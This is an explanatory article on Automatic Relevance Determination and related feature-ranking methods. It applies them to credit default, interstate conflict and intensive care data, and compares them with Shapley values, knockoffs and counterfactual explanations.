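In *Bayesian and Classical Feature Ranking for Interpretable BLDC Fault Diagnosis*, Bauer and Baranowski (2026) measured stability directly. They ranked 13 or 26 features of electric motors by several methods, using 184 observations and repeated five-fold cross-validation. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of features selected in both runs by the number selected in at least one. ARD's average ranged from 0.83 to 0.92 across six tasks. On one task with five selected features, it averaged 0.855, as it would if a little over four in ten pairs of runs disagreed about one feature and the rest agreed fully.

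That is fairly stable, but the test was easy. Any two training sets shared at least about three-quarters of their observations, and the model was a logistic regression, with no hidden units. Some of the competing scores are also uninformative. mRMR got a perfect 1.000 on one task by selecting all 13 features.

### What unlimited data could settle

Theorems for Gaussian processes with Matérn kernels establish which parameters one could learn from ever denser observations within a fixed region. These kernels allow rougher functions than the ARD kernel above. The simplest has covariance $s^2e^{-d/\ell}$ between points at distance $d$. At short distances this is approximately $s^2-(s^2/\ell)\,d$, so nearby points mostly provide information about the ratio $s^2/\ell$.

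Hao Zhang proved in 2004 that this ratio is all one can learn in up to three dimensions. Anderes (2009), in *On the consistent separation of scale and variance for Gaussian random fields*, illustrates the point with two simulated curves, one with variance 1 and lengthscale 0.5 and the other with variance 2 and lengthscale 1. No amount of data from the region would distinguish the two models with certainty. Anderes notes that Michael Stein had shown that the wrong model in such a pair can still predict about as well as the right one when observations are dense. In a neural network, large output weights can similarly compensate for small first-layer weights.

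Because of Zhang's theorem, Cai does not expect ARD to give reliable lengthscales. This seems too pessimistic for a ranking, which depends only on the ratios between lengthscales. Anderes proves that dense observations determine these ratios in any number of dimensions, provided the smoothness of the function is known. They also determine the lengthscales themselves in more than four dimensions. Pillai (2026) shows in *Microergodicity implies orthogonality of Matérn fields on bounded domains in $\mathbb{R}^4$* that the lengthscale is also identifiable in four dimensions, the remaining case, though information about it accumulates very slowly. So Zhang's theorem does not directly apply to a model with 23 inputs.

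These theorems assume that observations fill the input region in every direction, and the bank's data do not. A grid with just two values for each of the 23 attributes would have 8.4 million points, but the bank has only 30,000 records, and the six bill amounts in them may lie close to a single line. If the bank's lengthscales are unstable, the likely reasons are sparse data and near-duplicate attributes.

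### Where to draw the line

Even with a stable ranking, the bank still needs a cut-off to decide which attributes to keep. Fitted scales rarely reach exactly zero. Some versions of ARD do produce exact zeros in linear models, but about 32% of pure noise inputs still survive. Ranking by a sensitivity measure would also require a cut-off. Park, Borth and colleagues (2020) point out in *Variable selection for Gaussian process regression through a sparse projection* that work on sensitivity rankings also leaves open how many inputs to select.

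The attributes removed by a fixed cut-off, such as a scale below 0.1, depend on the units of the inputs and on how many near-duplicates each attribute has. Cutting at the largest gap in the sorted scores works when the scores form two clear clusters but is arbitrary when they decline smoothly.

A better approach, which Cai traces to Linkletter and colleagues in 2006, is to add an artificial input known to be irrelevant, such as a column of random numbers or a shuffled copy of a real attribute. The bank then keeps the attributes that score clearly higher than the artificial one. A small lead is not enough, because a useless attribute that behaves like the random column will score higher than it about half the time. If the bank repeated the fit with 99 different random columns, such an attribute would outscore all of them only about 1% of the time.

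Another weakness of the random column is that it is uncorrelated with everything else. A useless attribute that closely resembles a useful one can take part of the useful one's score, as happened with the identical attributes, and so pass the test easily.

### A null model in genetics

Repeated fits take a lot of computing time when there are many inputs. In *Bayesian Neural Networks for Genetic Association Studies of Complex Disease*, Beam, Motsinger-Reif and Doyle (2014) wanted to find which of 1,000 genetic markers affect a disease. They calculated that a conventional permutation test would require 20,000 refits, or about two weeks per dataset for one popular method, so they mathematically derived the score of an irrelevant marker instead.

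Their network had five hidden units, and each marker's variance had an inverse-gamma prior with a mean of 0.5. They assumed that an irrelevant marker's weights keep following their prior. In that case, redrawing the variance given the weights leaves its expected value at 0.5, however often the sampler does so. Their test estimates the probability that a marker's mean variance exceeds 0.5.

The assumption fits a marker better when the data are uninformative about it than when they show it to be useless. In the second case, the data would push the marker's weights towards zero and its variance below the baseline, so the test should be conservative about declaring markers relevant. Beam and colleagues also flattened the posterior heavily to keep the sampler moving, so the probabilities are not ordinary posterior probabilities.

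They simulated 6,000 datasets, each with 1,000 patients, 1,000 healthy controls, two markers that affected the disease and 998 that did not. The network found both relevant markers more often than a standard chi-squared test under nearly all conditions. At the chosen cut-off, about 0.5% of irrelevant markers passed, which is about five false discoveries per dataset alongside at most two true ones. In harder simulations, each dataset had 50 markers, and the two that affected the disease did so almost entirely in combination. About 6% of irrelevant markers passed in these simulations, or about three per dataset.

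On real tuberculosis data, with 16,925 markers and only 104 people, the five highest probabilities of involvement were between 0.498 and 0.524. These values are so close that their order means very little, and Beam and colleagues say the sample is too small to tell which markers would hold up in a larger study.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues introduced in this general form in 2018, control the proportion of false discoveries directly. For each attribute $x_i$, the analyst constructs an artificial partner $\tilde x_i$ that has the same relationships with the other attributes but no connection with the outcome beyond what the real attributes already explain. More precisely, swapping any attributes with their partners must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs unchanged. The bank would train its network on 46 inputs and compute, for each pair,

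$$W_i = Z_i - \tilde Z_i,$$

where $Z_i$ and $\tilde Z_i$ are the importance scores of the real attribute and its knockoff. For a useless attribute, $W_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. For a target rate $q$, the filter selects every attribute with $W_i \ge T$, where

$$T = \min\Big\{t>0:\ \frac{1+\#\{i: W_i\le -t\}}{\#\{i: W_i\ge t\}}\le q\Big\}.$$

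On average, at most a fraction $q$ of the selected attributes are then false discoveries. This guarantee holds even if the importance score is poor, as long as the score treats real attributes and knockoffs alike. If ARD undervalues an attribute with a linear effect, the filter may miss it, but the false discovery rate stays at or below $q$.

If two attributes are identical, each one's knockoff must be identical to them too, so neither attribute can reliably score higher than its knockoff. The filter will therefore tend to select neither. This is correct by the filter's own definition, because neither attribute adds anything once the other is known. But a bank that dropped both would lose whatever information they share.

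Mbuvha, Boulkaibet and Marwala (2020) tested ARD inside this filter in *An Automatic Relevance Determination Prior Bayesian Neural Network for Controlled Variable Selection*. They scored each input by the sum of its squared first-layer weights, $\sum_j w_{ij}^2$, in a network trained with ARD. They compared this score with the same sum from an ordinary network and with a score from a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

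In their simulation, the outcome was half the cube of a weighted sum of 100 inputs, plus noise. Ten randomly chosen inputs had a weight of 3.5 and the rest had a weight of zero. Neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.5, which halved with each further step apart. Over 100 random initialisations, all three filters kept the false discovery rate below its target. (Their printed formula for this rate counts the relevant inputs, apparently by mistake.) The ARD version found more of the relevant inputs than the other two, but its advantage over the ordinary network was significant only at the 10% level.

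They also applied the filters to 7,384 records from a Norwegian wind farm, with 11 candidate inputs. The table gives the prediction error of a network trained on the inputs each filter selected, averaged over 30 initialisations.

| Target false discovery rate | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network weights | 7,258 | 6,745 | 7,428 | 4,398 | 3,230 |
| ARD network weights | 7,326 | 6,124 | 5,173 | 3,718 | 2,992 |

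ARD was slightly worse at the strictest target and better at the others, and Mbuvha and colleagues report significant differences for targets above 0.25. Both errors fell by more than half as the target loosened. The 1 in the numerator of the rule probably explains much of this, because the filter must select either no inputs or at least $1/q$, where $q$ is the target. At a target of 0.2, the minimum is five of the 11 inputs. The random forest filter selected nothing at any target below 0.5.

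These results support using ARD weights as a score within the filter, but they don't address the comparison between linear and curved effects, since all ten relevant inputs in the simulation entered through the same cube. With a target of 0.1, the bank would have to select at least ten of the 23 attributes. It would also have to construct valid knockoffs for a mixture of categories and highly skewed amounts, which is much harder than for Gaussian inputs. Even then, the guarantee would apply to the selected set as a whole, not to the order of the attributes.

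### What is proved about finding the relevant inputs

Jiang and Tokdar (2019), in *Variable Selection Consistency of Gaussian Process Regression*, study a Gaussian process model in which each input has an on-off switch, as in a spike-and-slab prior, and all the inputs that are on share one scale. They prove that the total posterior probability of all wrong sets of inputs goes to zero as the number of records grows. The number of candidate inputs can grow much faster than the number of records.

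The proof treats missing and superfluous inputs separately. A model that omits a relevant input stays at least a fixed distance from the true function, so enough data will rule it out. A model with a superfluous input can still approach the true function, but more slowly. If the function has smoothness β (roughly, its number of derivatives) and depends on $d_0$ inputs, the best possible error with $n$ records shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d_0)}$. With β = 2 and $d_0$ = 2 this is $n^{-1/3}$, and one extra input makes it $n^{-2/7}$. At 30,000 records, the second is about 1.6 times the first. Jiang and Tokdar show that this kind of slowdown makes the larger model less probable.

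The proof works only if the true function has limited smoothness, because the slowdown is too slight when the function is infinitely smooth. It also assumes that the noise level is known and that the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, so it does not cover the bank's correlated bills.

The theorem does not cover plain ARD, which uses fitted lengthscales and a cut-off chosen by the analyst instead of switches. Cai lists a consistency theorem for plain ARD as an open problem. For linear models, such a theorem cannot hold for the simplest rule, keeping every input whose scale is above zero, because the 32% survival rate does not fall as the data grow.

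Cai nevertheless considers the ranking usually correct when there are few inputs, and tests it as their number rises. Cai takes 150 observations of a function of three inputs of decreasing strength, then adds irrelevant inputs in stages, refitting a Gaussian process each time. With 40 inputs in total, the two strongest still score well above the irrelevant ones. The weakest input's score has fallen almost to theirs, so a cut-off could easily remove it or let irrelevant inputs through. Cai recommends plain ARD for up to roughly twenty inputs and a few thousand records. For defensible claims about which inputs matter, Cai advises against relying on raw lengthscales at all, and suggests spike-and-slab models or measures based on predictions instead.

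## Uses in loan default, interstate conflict and intensive care

Researchers have used ARD, or a close relative of it, to draw conclusions about who defaults on a loan, why countries come into conflict and which measurements predict death in intensive care. Nobody knows the true relevance of the inputs in these records, so the rankings can only be judged by other evidence, such as how much accuracy a model loses without a given input and what other models find in the same data.

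### Loan default

Mbuvha and colleagues trained three networks, each with five hidden units, on 70% of the 30,000 Taiwanese cardholders and tested them on the other 9,000. Two networks used ARD, one fitted by MacKay's Gaussian approximation and the other sampled by HMC. The third was sampled by HMC without ARD. Their main measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5. The sampled ARD network scored 0.7783, the Gaussian one 0.7753, and the network without ARD 0.7079.

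The attribute PAY_0 ranked first in both ARD networks. PAY_3, the credit limit and PAY_AMT2 were also important in both, while education was important only in the sampled network. Mbuvha and colleagues take the overlap as a sign of robustness, which would strengthen their claim that the ranking shows what drives credit risk.

The paper describes PAY_0 as the payment status six months ago, but according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, it is the status in September 2005, the latest month in the data. The paper seems to count forward from the oldest month, because it also places PAY_AMT2, the August payment, four months back. A lender who relied on it would tell customers that a late payment half a year ago counted most, when the top attribute is whether they were behind in the most recent month.

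There is a second problem in the table of errors, which has these columns:

| Network | True default | False non-default | True non-default | False default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC without ARD | 934 | 614 | 6,407 | 1,045 |
| Gaussian with ARD | 772 | 355 | 6,666 | 1,207 |
| HMC with ARD | 754 | 331 | 6,690 | 1,225 |

The last column, "false default", almost certainly counts the defaulters each network missed, although Mbuvha and colleagues read "false non-default" that way. All three networks were tested on the same data, so the number of actual defaulters must be the same in every row. Adding "true default" and "false default" gives 1,979 in every row, or 22.0% of the test set. This is close to the default rate of 22.12% that *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) gives for the whole dataset. On Mbuvha and colleagues' reading, the number of defaulters would be 934 +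 614 = 1,548 in the first row and 754 + 331 = 1,085 in the last. The figures of 331 and 355 are therefore almost certainly false alarms.

After the correction, the sampled ARD network has slightly more missed defaults than the Gaussian one (1,225 against 1,207), whereas Mbuvha and colleagues report slightly fewer. A missed default costs a lender much more than a false alarm. The network without ARD missed the fewest, 1,045, but raised 283 more false alarms than the sampled ARD network. These counts depend on the cut-off above which a network predicts default. The ARD networks have a higher AUC, so they would probably catch as many defaulters as the network without ARD if the bank lowered their cut-off.

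The gain in AUC is hard to interpret because the network without ARD did suspiciously badly. Its yes-or-no predictions of default alone give an AUC of 0.69, and using its probabilities raises this only to 0.71. For the sampled ARD network, the corresponding figures are 0.67 and 0.78. The sampler may not have converged without ARD, or the shared prior scale may have been a poor choice. Mbuvha and colleagues report no convergence checks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from ARD.

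### Other models on the same cardholders

Published results for the same data make it more likely that the baseline was poor. Chen and Ye trained an ordinary network with just two hidden units and no ARD, and its AUC was 0.786. The AUC rose to 0.789 when they removed gender, education, marital status and age. They then built an additive network, which has a separate small network for each attribute and adds their outputs, so an analyst can plot each attribute's contribution as a curve. Its AUC was also 0.789. A version in which later payment could never lower the predicted risk scored 0.792.

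*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked 16 types of model on 51 datasets, including the Taiwanese data. One of the models was the explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per attribute and a few terms for pairs of attributes. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) used only the 18 payment attributes. Its simplest model is a sum of decision trees that each split the data once, on one attribute, which amounts to a points-based scorecard. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) started from a conventional logistic scorecard and added a correction from boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees.

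| Source | Logistic regression | Additive or nearly additive model | Best unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Ye | 0.736 | 0.792 | 0.789 |
| Erickson and colleagues | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* | – | 0.772 | 0.776 |
| Kanziga and colleagues | 0.719 | – | 0.776 |

The test sets and attributes differ between rows, so small differences between them mean little. Within rows, logistic regression scores 0.04 to 0.06 below the best model, while additive models are within 0.005 of it. Even logistic regression scored higher than the network without ARD, which reached 0.708, although a network with five hidden units can approximate a logistic regression almost exactly. The ARD networks, at about 0.778, are no more accurate than additive models, whose curves a bank could print on a few pages.

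The hybrid is less transparent than its name suggests. By Kanziga and colleagues' measure, the scorecard supplied at least 90% of the prediction for only 6.3% of the test cardholders.

Chen and Ye measured sensitivity in their restricted additive network by the root mean square slope. The repayment statuses for September, July, April and June together made up 90% of the total. September and July are PAY_0 and PAY_3, so this measure and the relevance ranking, though quite different methods, agree that these attributes matter to the predictions. The credit limit and the August payment are not among the four. Min-max scaling may have raised the August payment's relevance score, though slopes also depend on the units.

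Removing education along with three other attributes did not reduce the AUC of Chen and Ye's network, so education seems to have had little or no predictive importance there. Its coding may explain its high score under ARD. The values 1, 2 and 3 stand for graduate school, university and high school, while 0, 4, 5 and 6 all mean "other". A network that treats these codes as quantities may need a sharply bent curve to fit them, and ARD gives bent curves high scores.

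The overlap between the two ARD networks' rankings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks shared the same records, scaling and architecture, and any distortion from these would appear in both rankings. The overlap does suggest that MacKay's approximation was accurate enough to identify the highest-scoring attributes.

In Chen and Ye's study, the default rate rises as September's payment goes from zero to three months late, then falls at four months. They suspect that companies sell seriously late debts to aggressive collection agencies, or that the riskiest customers never got into the sample. Their unrestricted additive network learned to lower the predicted risk for very late payers. They noticed this in the network's curves and corrected it, whereas a relevance score alone would have shown them only that September's payment status mattered.

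If debt collectors caused the fall, the pattern reflects how lenders responded to late payments as well as how risky the customers were. The ranking is therefore evidence that recent repayment status helps predict default, but it cannot show what causes default.

### Interstate conflict

Marwala had drawn a more ambitious conclusion from ARD about fifteen years before the loan study, in work first presented at a conference in 2004. In *Modeling and Controlling Interstate Conflict* (2007), Marwala and the political scientist Monica Lagazio predicted whether two countries would enter a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of military force, in a given year. The data contain 27,737 records from 1946 to 1992, each for one pair of countries in one year, and 892 of them mark the first year of a dispute. Only pairs that share a border or contain a major power are included.

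The network had ten hidden units and seven inputs:

- Democracy: the lower of the two countries' scores on a scale from −10 to 10.
- Dependency: trade between them as a share of GDP.
- Capability: the logarithm of the ratio of the stronger country's power to the weaker's.
- Distance: the logarithm of the distance between the capitals.
- Allies, Contiguity and Major Power: yes-or-no variables for an alliance, a shared border and the presence of a major power.

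Marwala trained the networks on 500 disputes and 500 peaceful cases and tested them on the remaining 392 disputes and 26,345 peaceful cases. The AUC was 0.82 for both the Gaussian approximation and HMC. The HMC network detected 286 of the 392 disputes but raised 6,851 false alarms, so 4% of its alarms were correct. The alarms are still useful for directing attention, because disputes made up only 1.5% of the test set.

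The equal training groups also inflate the network's probabilities. With every input at its minimum, the network gave a 52% probability of conflict. Adjusting the odds for the true share of disputes in the records lowers this to about 3.5%.

Political scientists were arguing over such models at the time. Nathaniel Beck, Gary King and Langche Zeng proposed neural networks in 2000 because they thought the usual statistical models miss how the causes of conflict interact and vary with context. Scott de Marchi, Christopher Gelpi and Jeffrey Grynaviski replied in 2004 that a better-specified logistic regression predicted about as well and was more useful for testing hypotheses. In a companion paper, *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (2007), Marwala, Lagazio and Tettey attribute the field's contradictory findings to simpler models and introduce ARD to make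 the network more transparent. Neither this paper nor the one it accompanies compares the network with a logistic regression.

### What an unsigned score cannot support

ARD ranked Dependency first, then Capability, Democracy and Allies. The other three variables ranked lower and were about equal. Marwala took Democracy's high rank as support for the theory that democracies never go to war with each other, and Dependency's high rank as support for the theory that trade promotes peace.

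However, a relevance score does not show the direction of an input's effect. Suppose someone reversed the democracy scale, so that 10 meant extreme autocracy. Reversing the signs of the ten weights leaving that input and adjusting the hidden biases would preserve every prediction. The score depends on the squares of the weights, so it would stay the same apart from a small effect through the prior on the biases, even though high values would now go with disputes instead of peace. A high score for Democracy is therefore equally consistent with the theory that democracy prevents conflict and the theory that it causes conflict. Marwala and colleagues cite evidence for both, with one study finding democracies less prone to war and another finding that democratisation makes war more likely.

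The papers test the direction of a variable's effect separately, by moving inputs between their minimum and maximum values. Raising Democracy from minimum to maximum, with every other variable at its minimum, changed the prediction from conflict to peace. The papers report identical accuracy figures but differ on which other variables have this effect. Marwala reports that five of the seven variables could each change the prediction to peace alone, while Marwala and colleagues list only Democracy and Dependency.

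Even a reliable sign would describe only the network's behaviour. Suppose hostility between governments reduces trade and causes disputes, but trade itself has no effect on disputes. Hostile pairs trade little and have a 10% chance of a dispute, while friendly pairs trade a lot and have a 1% chance. A network given only trade figures would learn to predict a tenth of the risk for pairs that trade a lot. Subsidising trade between hostile countries would lower the predicted risk without preventing any disputes. Marwala and colleagues use the previous year's values of each variable to make a causal reading more plausible, but governments can cut trade a year before a dispute they expect.

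The evidence is also a poor test of the theory about war. The companion paper defines its disputes as falling below the threshold of war, so a model of them cannot show that democracies never fight wars.

### Leaving out variables, and another network

To test predictive importance directly, Marwala and colleagues retrained the network without each variable in turn, and the results agreed well with ARD. But Habtemariam, Marwala and Lagazio (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Management*, obtained quite different rankings from the same records. They trained an ordinary network with ten hidden units, which had an AUC of 0.81, and ranked the variables by how much its predictions changed when each variable was set to its extremes. They also trained support vector machines, another kind of classifier, and ranked the variables by how well each one predicted disputes on its own.

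| Variable | ARD rank | AUC without it (0.82 with all) | Sensitivity rank, ordinary network | Rank when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 1 | 0.7914 | 6 | 6 |
| Capability | 2 | 0.7945 | 2 | 4 |
| Democracy | 3 | 0.7951 | 1 | 5 |
| Allies | 4 | 0.8030 | 5 | 7 |
| Distance | 5–7 | 0.8080 | 4 | 2 |
| Contiguity | 5–7 | 0.8140 | 3 | 1 |
| Major Power | 5–7 | 0.8173 | 7 | 3 |

The second and third columns are the best evidence in these papers that a relevance score can track predictive importance. The order of the top three is uncertain because they differ by less than 0.004, while Habtemariam and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.01 for a single AUC on this test set.

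The three variables ARD ranked lowest are the three that predict best alone. The choice of records probably explains part of this. Every pair of states in the data without a shared border includes a major power, so Contiguity and Major Power carry overlapping information, and a network can partly replace either one with the other. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence that borders and great powers don't matter.

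The disagreement over Dependency matters in practice because Marwala went on to propose "controlling" conflict. For each of the 286 disputes that the network had correctly predicted, an optimiser searched for values of the four changeable variables that would change the prediction to peace. Changing Dependency alone worked in all 286 cases, as did changing Capability alone. Changing Democracy alone worked in 90% of cases, and changing Allies alone in 77%. Marwala describes these as conflicts that countries could have avoided, and recommends that policy makers increase all four variables.

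In Habtemariam and colleagues' network, by contrast, raising Dependency to its maximum changed the prediction to peace in only 20 of 297 correctly predicted disputes, while raising Democracy changed it in all of them. The two networks are almost equally accurate, but a government using them to choose between trade and democracy programmes would reach opposite conclusions. Even in Marwala and colleagues' worked example, Democracy needed the smallest relative change to produce a prediction of peace and Dependency the largest.

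The advice on Capability doesn't make sense even if one accepts the causal claim. Marwala suggests raising it through military spending, but Capability is a ratio. It stays the same if both countries double their power and falls if only the weaker one arms, so the recommendation amounts to arming the stronger side.

The companion paper is more careful. Marwala and colleagues warn against applying the model blindly, want human experts to choose among its suggestions, and acknowledge that its many false alarms would waste resources. They still consider it important that ARD, the changes to inputs and the control experiments point to a similar causal structure. But all three methods examine essentially the same model, so their agreement is much stronger evidence about that model than about the causes of disputes.

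### Intensive care

In *Interpretable Outcome Prediction with Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks in Intensive Care*, Overweg, Popkes and colleagues (2019) made a more modest claim and tested it better. They wanted to know which measurements a network could ignore when predicting whether a patient would die. The weights leaving each input shared a scale under a horseshoe prior, which shrinks weak inputs severely and strong ones very little. They fitted a simple approximation to the posterior because this is faster than sampling.

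The first dataset, MIMIC-III, has 17,903 records from general intensive care, with 17 measurements averaged over the first 48 hours. Of these patients, 13.5% died. The second, CENTER-TBI, has 38 features for 1,613 patients with traumatic brain injury, of whom 25% died. The table gives the AUC from ten-fold cross-validation.

| Model | MIMIC-III | CENTER-TBI |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian prior | 0.807 | 0.871 |
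| Linear, horseshoe prior | 0.807 | 0.874 |
| Network, Gaussian prior | 0.830 | 0.869 |
| Network, horseshoe prior | 0.831 | 0.873 |
| Standard error | 0.004 | 0.013 |

On MIMIC-III, the networks clearly beat the linear models, but the horseshoe prior made almost no difference. On CENTER-TBI, all four models performed equally well within the margin of error. A hospital treating brain injuries could therefore use a linear model, whose coefficients doctors can read, without losing measurable accuracy.

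The horseshoe prior's advantage over the Gaussian prior was in choosing inputs. Its average weights fell into two groups that differed by orders of magnitude, which gave an obvious cut-off that the Gaussian prior lacked. Overweg and colleagues then retrained the MIMIC-III network without the rejected inputs and found no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the network did not need those inputs as a group, but it doesn't test the ranking of the inputs that remained.

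Their check against known answers is less convincing. They simulated data with 512 inputs, of which 20 mattered, but tested only the linear version of the model. Its average error in recovering the weights was 0.40, compared with 0.16 in earlier work that used sampling.

On MIMIC-III, the network rejected height, capillary refill rate (how fast colour returns to the skin after pressure) and the total score on the Glasgow coma scale. That total is the sum of the eye, verbal and motor scores, all of which the network kept, so it still had information about the patient's level of consciousness. The linear model kept the total as well. As with the bank's duplicate attributes, the network may reject an input simply because others carry the same information.

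Capillary refill scored low for a different reason. The clinical expert expected it to matter, but hospitals had recorded it for very few patients. Overweg and colleagues replaced missing values with the average, so nearly all patients had the same value and the network could learn little from it. Low blood pressure in the brain injury data may be a similar case. Doctors consider such episodes important, but both horseshoe models gave them little weight, and Overweg and colleagues suspect that staff often fail to notice them. A hospital that stopped measuring either one because of its low score could be mistaking missing data for a lack of clinical importance.

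On MIMIC-III, only the network selected blood pH. A pH above or below the healthy range of about 7.35 to 7.45 is dangerous, and a linear model fits that relationship badly. A doctor could not learn from the score alone that both high and low pH are dangerous.

For brain injuries, Overweg and colleagues compared their selection with IMPACT, an established model for predicting outcomes. The network selected 11 of the 38 features, including six of the ten that IMPACT uses. A random selection of 11 would include about three. The four IMPACT features it missed were low oxygen, low blood pressure, bleeding around the brain and haemoglobin. Overweg and colleagues offer plausible medical reasons for several of the differences, but they proposed them after seeing the results, so these still need testing on other patients.

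### Motor faults

The more recent motor-fault ranking by Bauer and Baranowski avoids several of these difficulties because their logistic regression has no hidden units. They score a signal by $\Pr(|\beta_j|>\epsilon\mid D)$, the posterior probability that its coefficient $\beta_j$ exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$ in size. The coefficient is the slope of the log-odds, so the score does not favour curved effects over straight ones. Unlike a single fitted scale, the score also accounts for uncertainty, but it still depends on the signal's units and the choice of $\epsilon$. The absolute value removes the sign, but an engineer can recover it from the coefficient, which is impossible with the ten separate weights leaving each input of Marwala's network.

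## Ranking inputs, explaining one decision and describing the model's reasoning

Someone who asks a bank to explain its network may want to know which attributes matter across all cardholders, why the network gave one applicant a particular probability, or what the network calculates to reach it. ARD addresses only which attributes matter overall, and its scores are an imperfect guide even to that. Even a perfect ranking would not explain an individual decision, as a model with two attributes shows.

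### Two applicants and one ranking

Suppose a network has learned these probabilities of default from two yes-or-no attributes, and the four kinds of cardholder are equally common.

| | Small bill | Large bill |
|---|---|---|
| Pays on time | 25% | 5% |
| Pays late | 35% | 55% |

Ana pays late and has a large bill, so the network gives her 55%. Ben also has a large bill but pays on time, and gets 5%. With a small bill, Ana would be at 35% and Ben at 25%. A large bill therefore counts against Ana by 20 percentage points and in Ben's favour by 20. This could make sense if people who pay large bills on time are heavy users with money to spare, while people who fall behind on large bills are in financial trouble.

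ARD gives the bill one scale for all applicants. Like Democracy's score in Marwala's network, that scale does not show direction, so it would be the same if the network had learned the table with its two columns swapped. Ana's large bill would then help her and Ben's would hurt him, so the same ranking is compatible with opposite reasons for each applicant.

Besides omitting direction and interactions, a single relevance score doesn't show where an input's effect changes. A high score for repayment status could mean that the risk jumps after one month of late payment or after three. It also can't show that an attribute matters for only a few people. Paananen and colleagues imagine a medical measurement that has little relevance on average but clearly indicates, for some patients, how far a disease has progressed. Their KL score helps here because it is calculated separately for each case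 before being averaged. It still gives only the size of the effect, and neither it nor ARD describes what the hidden units compute.

### Shapley values for one applicant

A common way to explain a single prediction is to divide it among the attributes. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the bank fixes the attributes in the set $S$ at Ana's values and lets the others vary as they do in the records:

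- With nothing fixed, the average is 30%.
- With only the bill fixed, it is the average of 55% and 5%, which is 30%.
- With only late payment fixed, it is the average of 55% and 35%, which is 45%.
- With both fixed, it is 55%.

The bill's contribution depends on the order. If the bank fixes the bill first, the average does not move. If it fixes late payment first, adding the bill raises the average by 10 points. The Shapley value is the mean over both orders:

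$$\phi_{\text{bill}} = \tfrac12(30-30)+\tfrac12(55-45) = 5, \qquad \phi_{\text{late}} = \tfrac12(45-30)+\tfrac12(55-30) = 20 .$$

The two values add up to the 25 points that separate Ana from the average cardholder. Ben's values are −5 and −20, so the method captures the difference in direction that the ranking missed. With $d$ attributes, the formula that Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, give is

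$$\phi_i = \frac1d\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

For the bank's 23 attributes the sum has 4.2 million terms, so software approximates it. The usual approximation is KernelSHAP.

Ana could easily misread her Shapley value of 5 points, because a smaller bill would lower her risk by 20 points. The Shapley value is smaller because it averages over the two orders. In one of them, half of the comparison cases pay on time, and a large bill lowers the risk for those cases.

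The values also depend on what "lets the others vary" means. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that their proof leaves the choice of $v$ open. The interventional version draws the remaining attributes from all cardholders, while the observational version draws them only from cardholders who share the fixed values. Suppose 80% of late payers and 20% of punctual payers have large bills. Ana's bill then gets 2 points under the interventional version and 6.5 under the observational one, and both are correct Shapley values for the same network and applicant.

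Analysts often rank inputs globally by averaging their absolute Shapley values over many cases. In the original example, this gives 15 points for late payment and 5 for the bill, and again loses the signs. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that such reports commonly omit uncertainty and stability as well as direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar loss when scoring a language model's internal features. Over 100 sentences, per-sentence scores indicated the direction of a feature's effect better than averaged scores did.

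### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. If the bank refuses everyone whose probability of default is above $t$, it looks for the closest acceptable alternative $x'$ to the applicant's record $x$:

$$\min_{x'}\ \text{distance}(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad p(x')\le t .$$

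With a cut-off of 40%, the bank could tell Ana that it would have approved her with a small bill, which would have lowered her predicted risk to 35%, or with punctual payments, which would have lowered it to 5%. Changing the bill alone would have been enough, even though it accounts for only a fifth of her Shapley total. With a cut-off of 30%, only the change in payments would have been enough.

This is easier for Ana to act on than a list of scores, but it describes only the network's output. Marwala's search for changes that would turn a predicted dispute into peace was the same kind of calculation and also could not establish what would happen in the world. The advice can also be perverse. Chen and Ye's unrestricted additive network lowered the predicted risk of people who were very late with payments. An applicant who was three months behind might get advice to fall further behind from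 a counterfactual search on such a network.

Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no method that gives each person a single explanation can always point towards a change that works and also give similar people similar explanations. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose bills are either below $1,000 or above $3,000. The smallest change that would win approval is a decrease for someone with bills of $1,990 and an increase for someone with bills of $2,010. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people several explanations, which would also suit Ana, who has two routes to approval.

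### When the methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had encountered such disagreements. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: KernelSHAP, four methods that use slopes, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on randomly altered versions of the case. For a network predicting reoffending from seven attributes, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 attributes. When practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of their responses they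 either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

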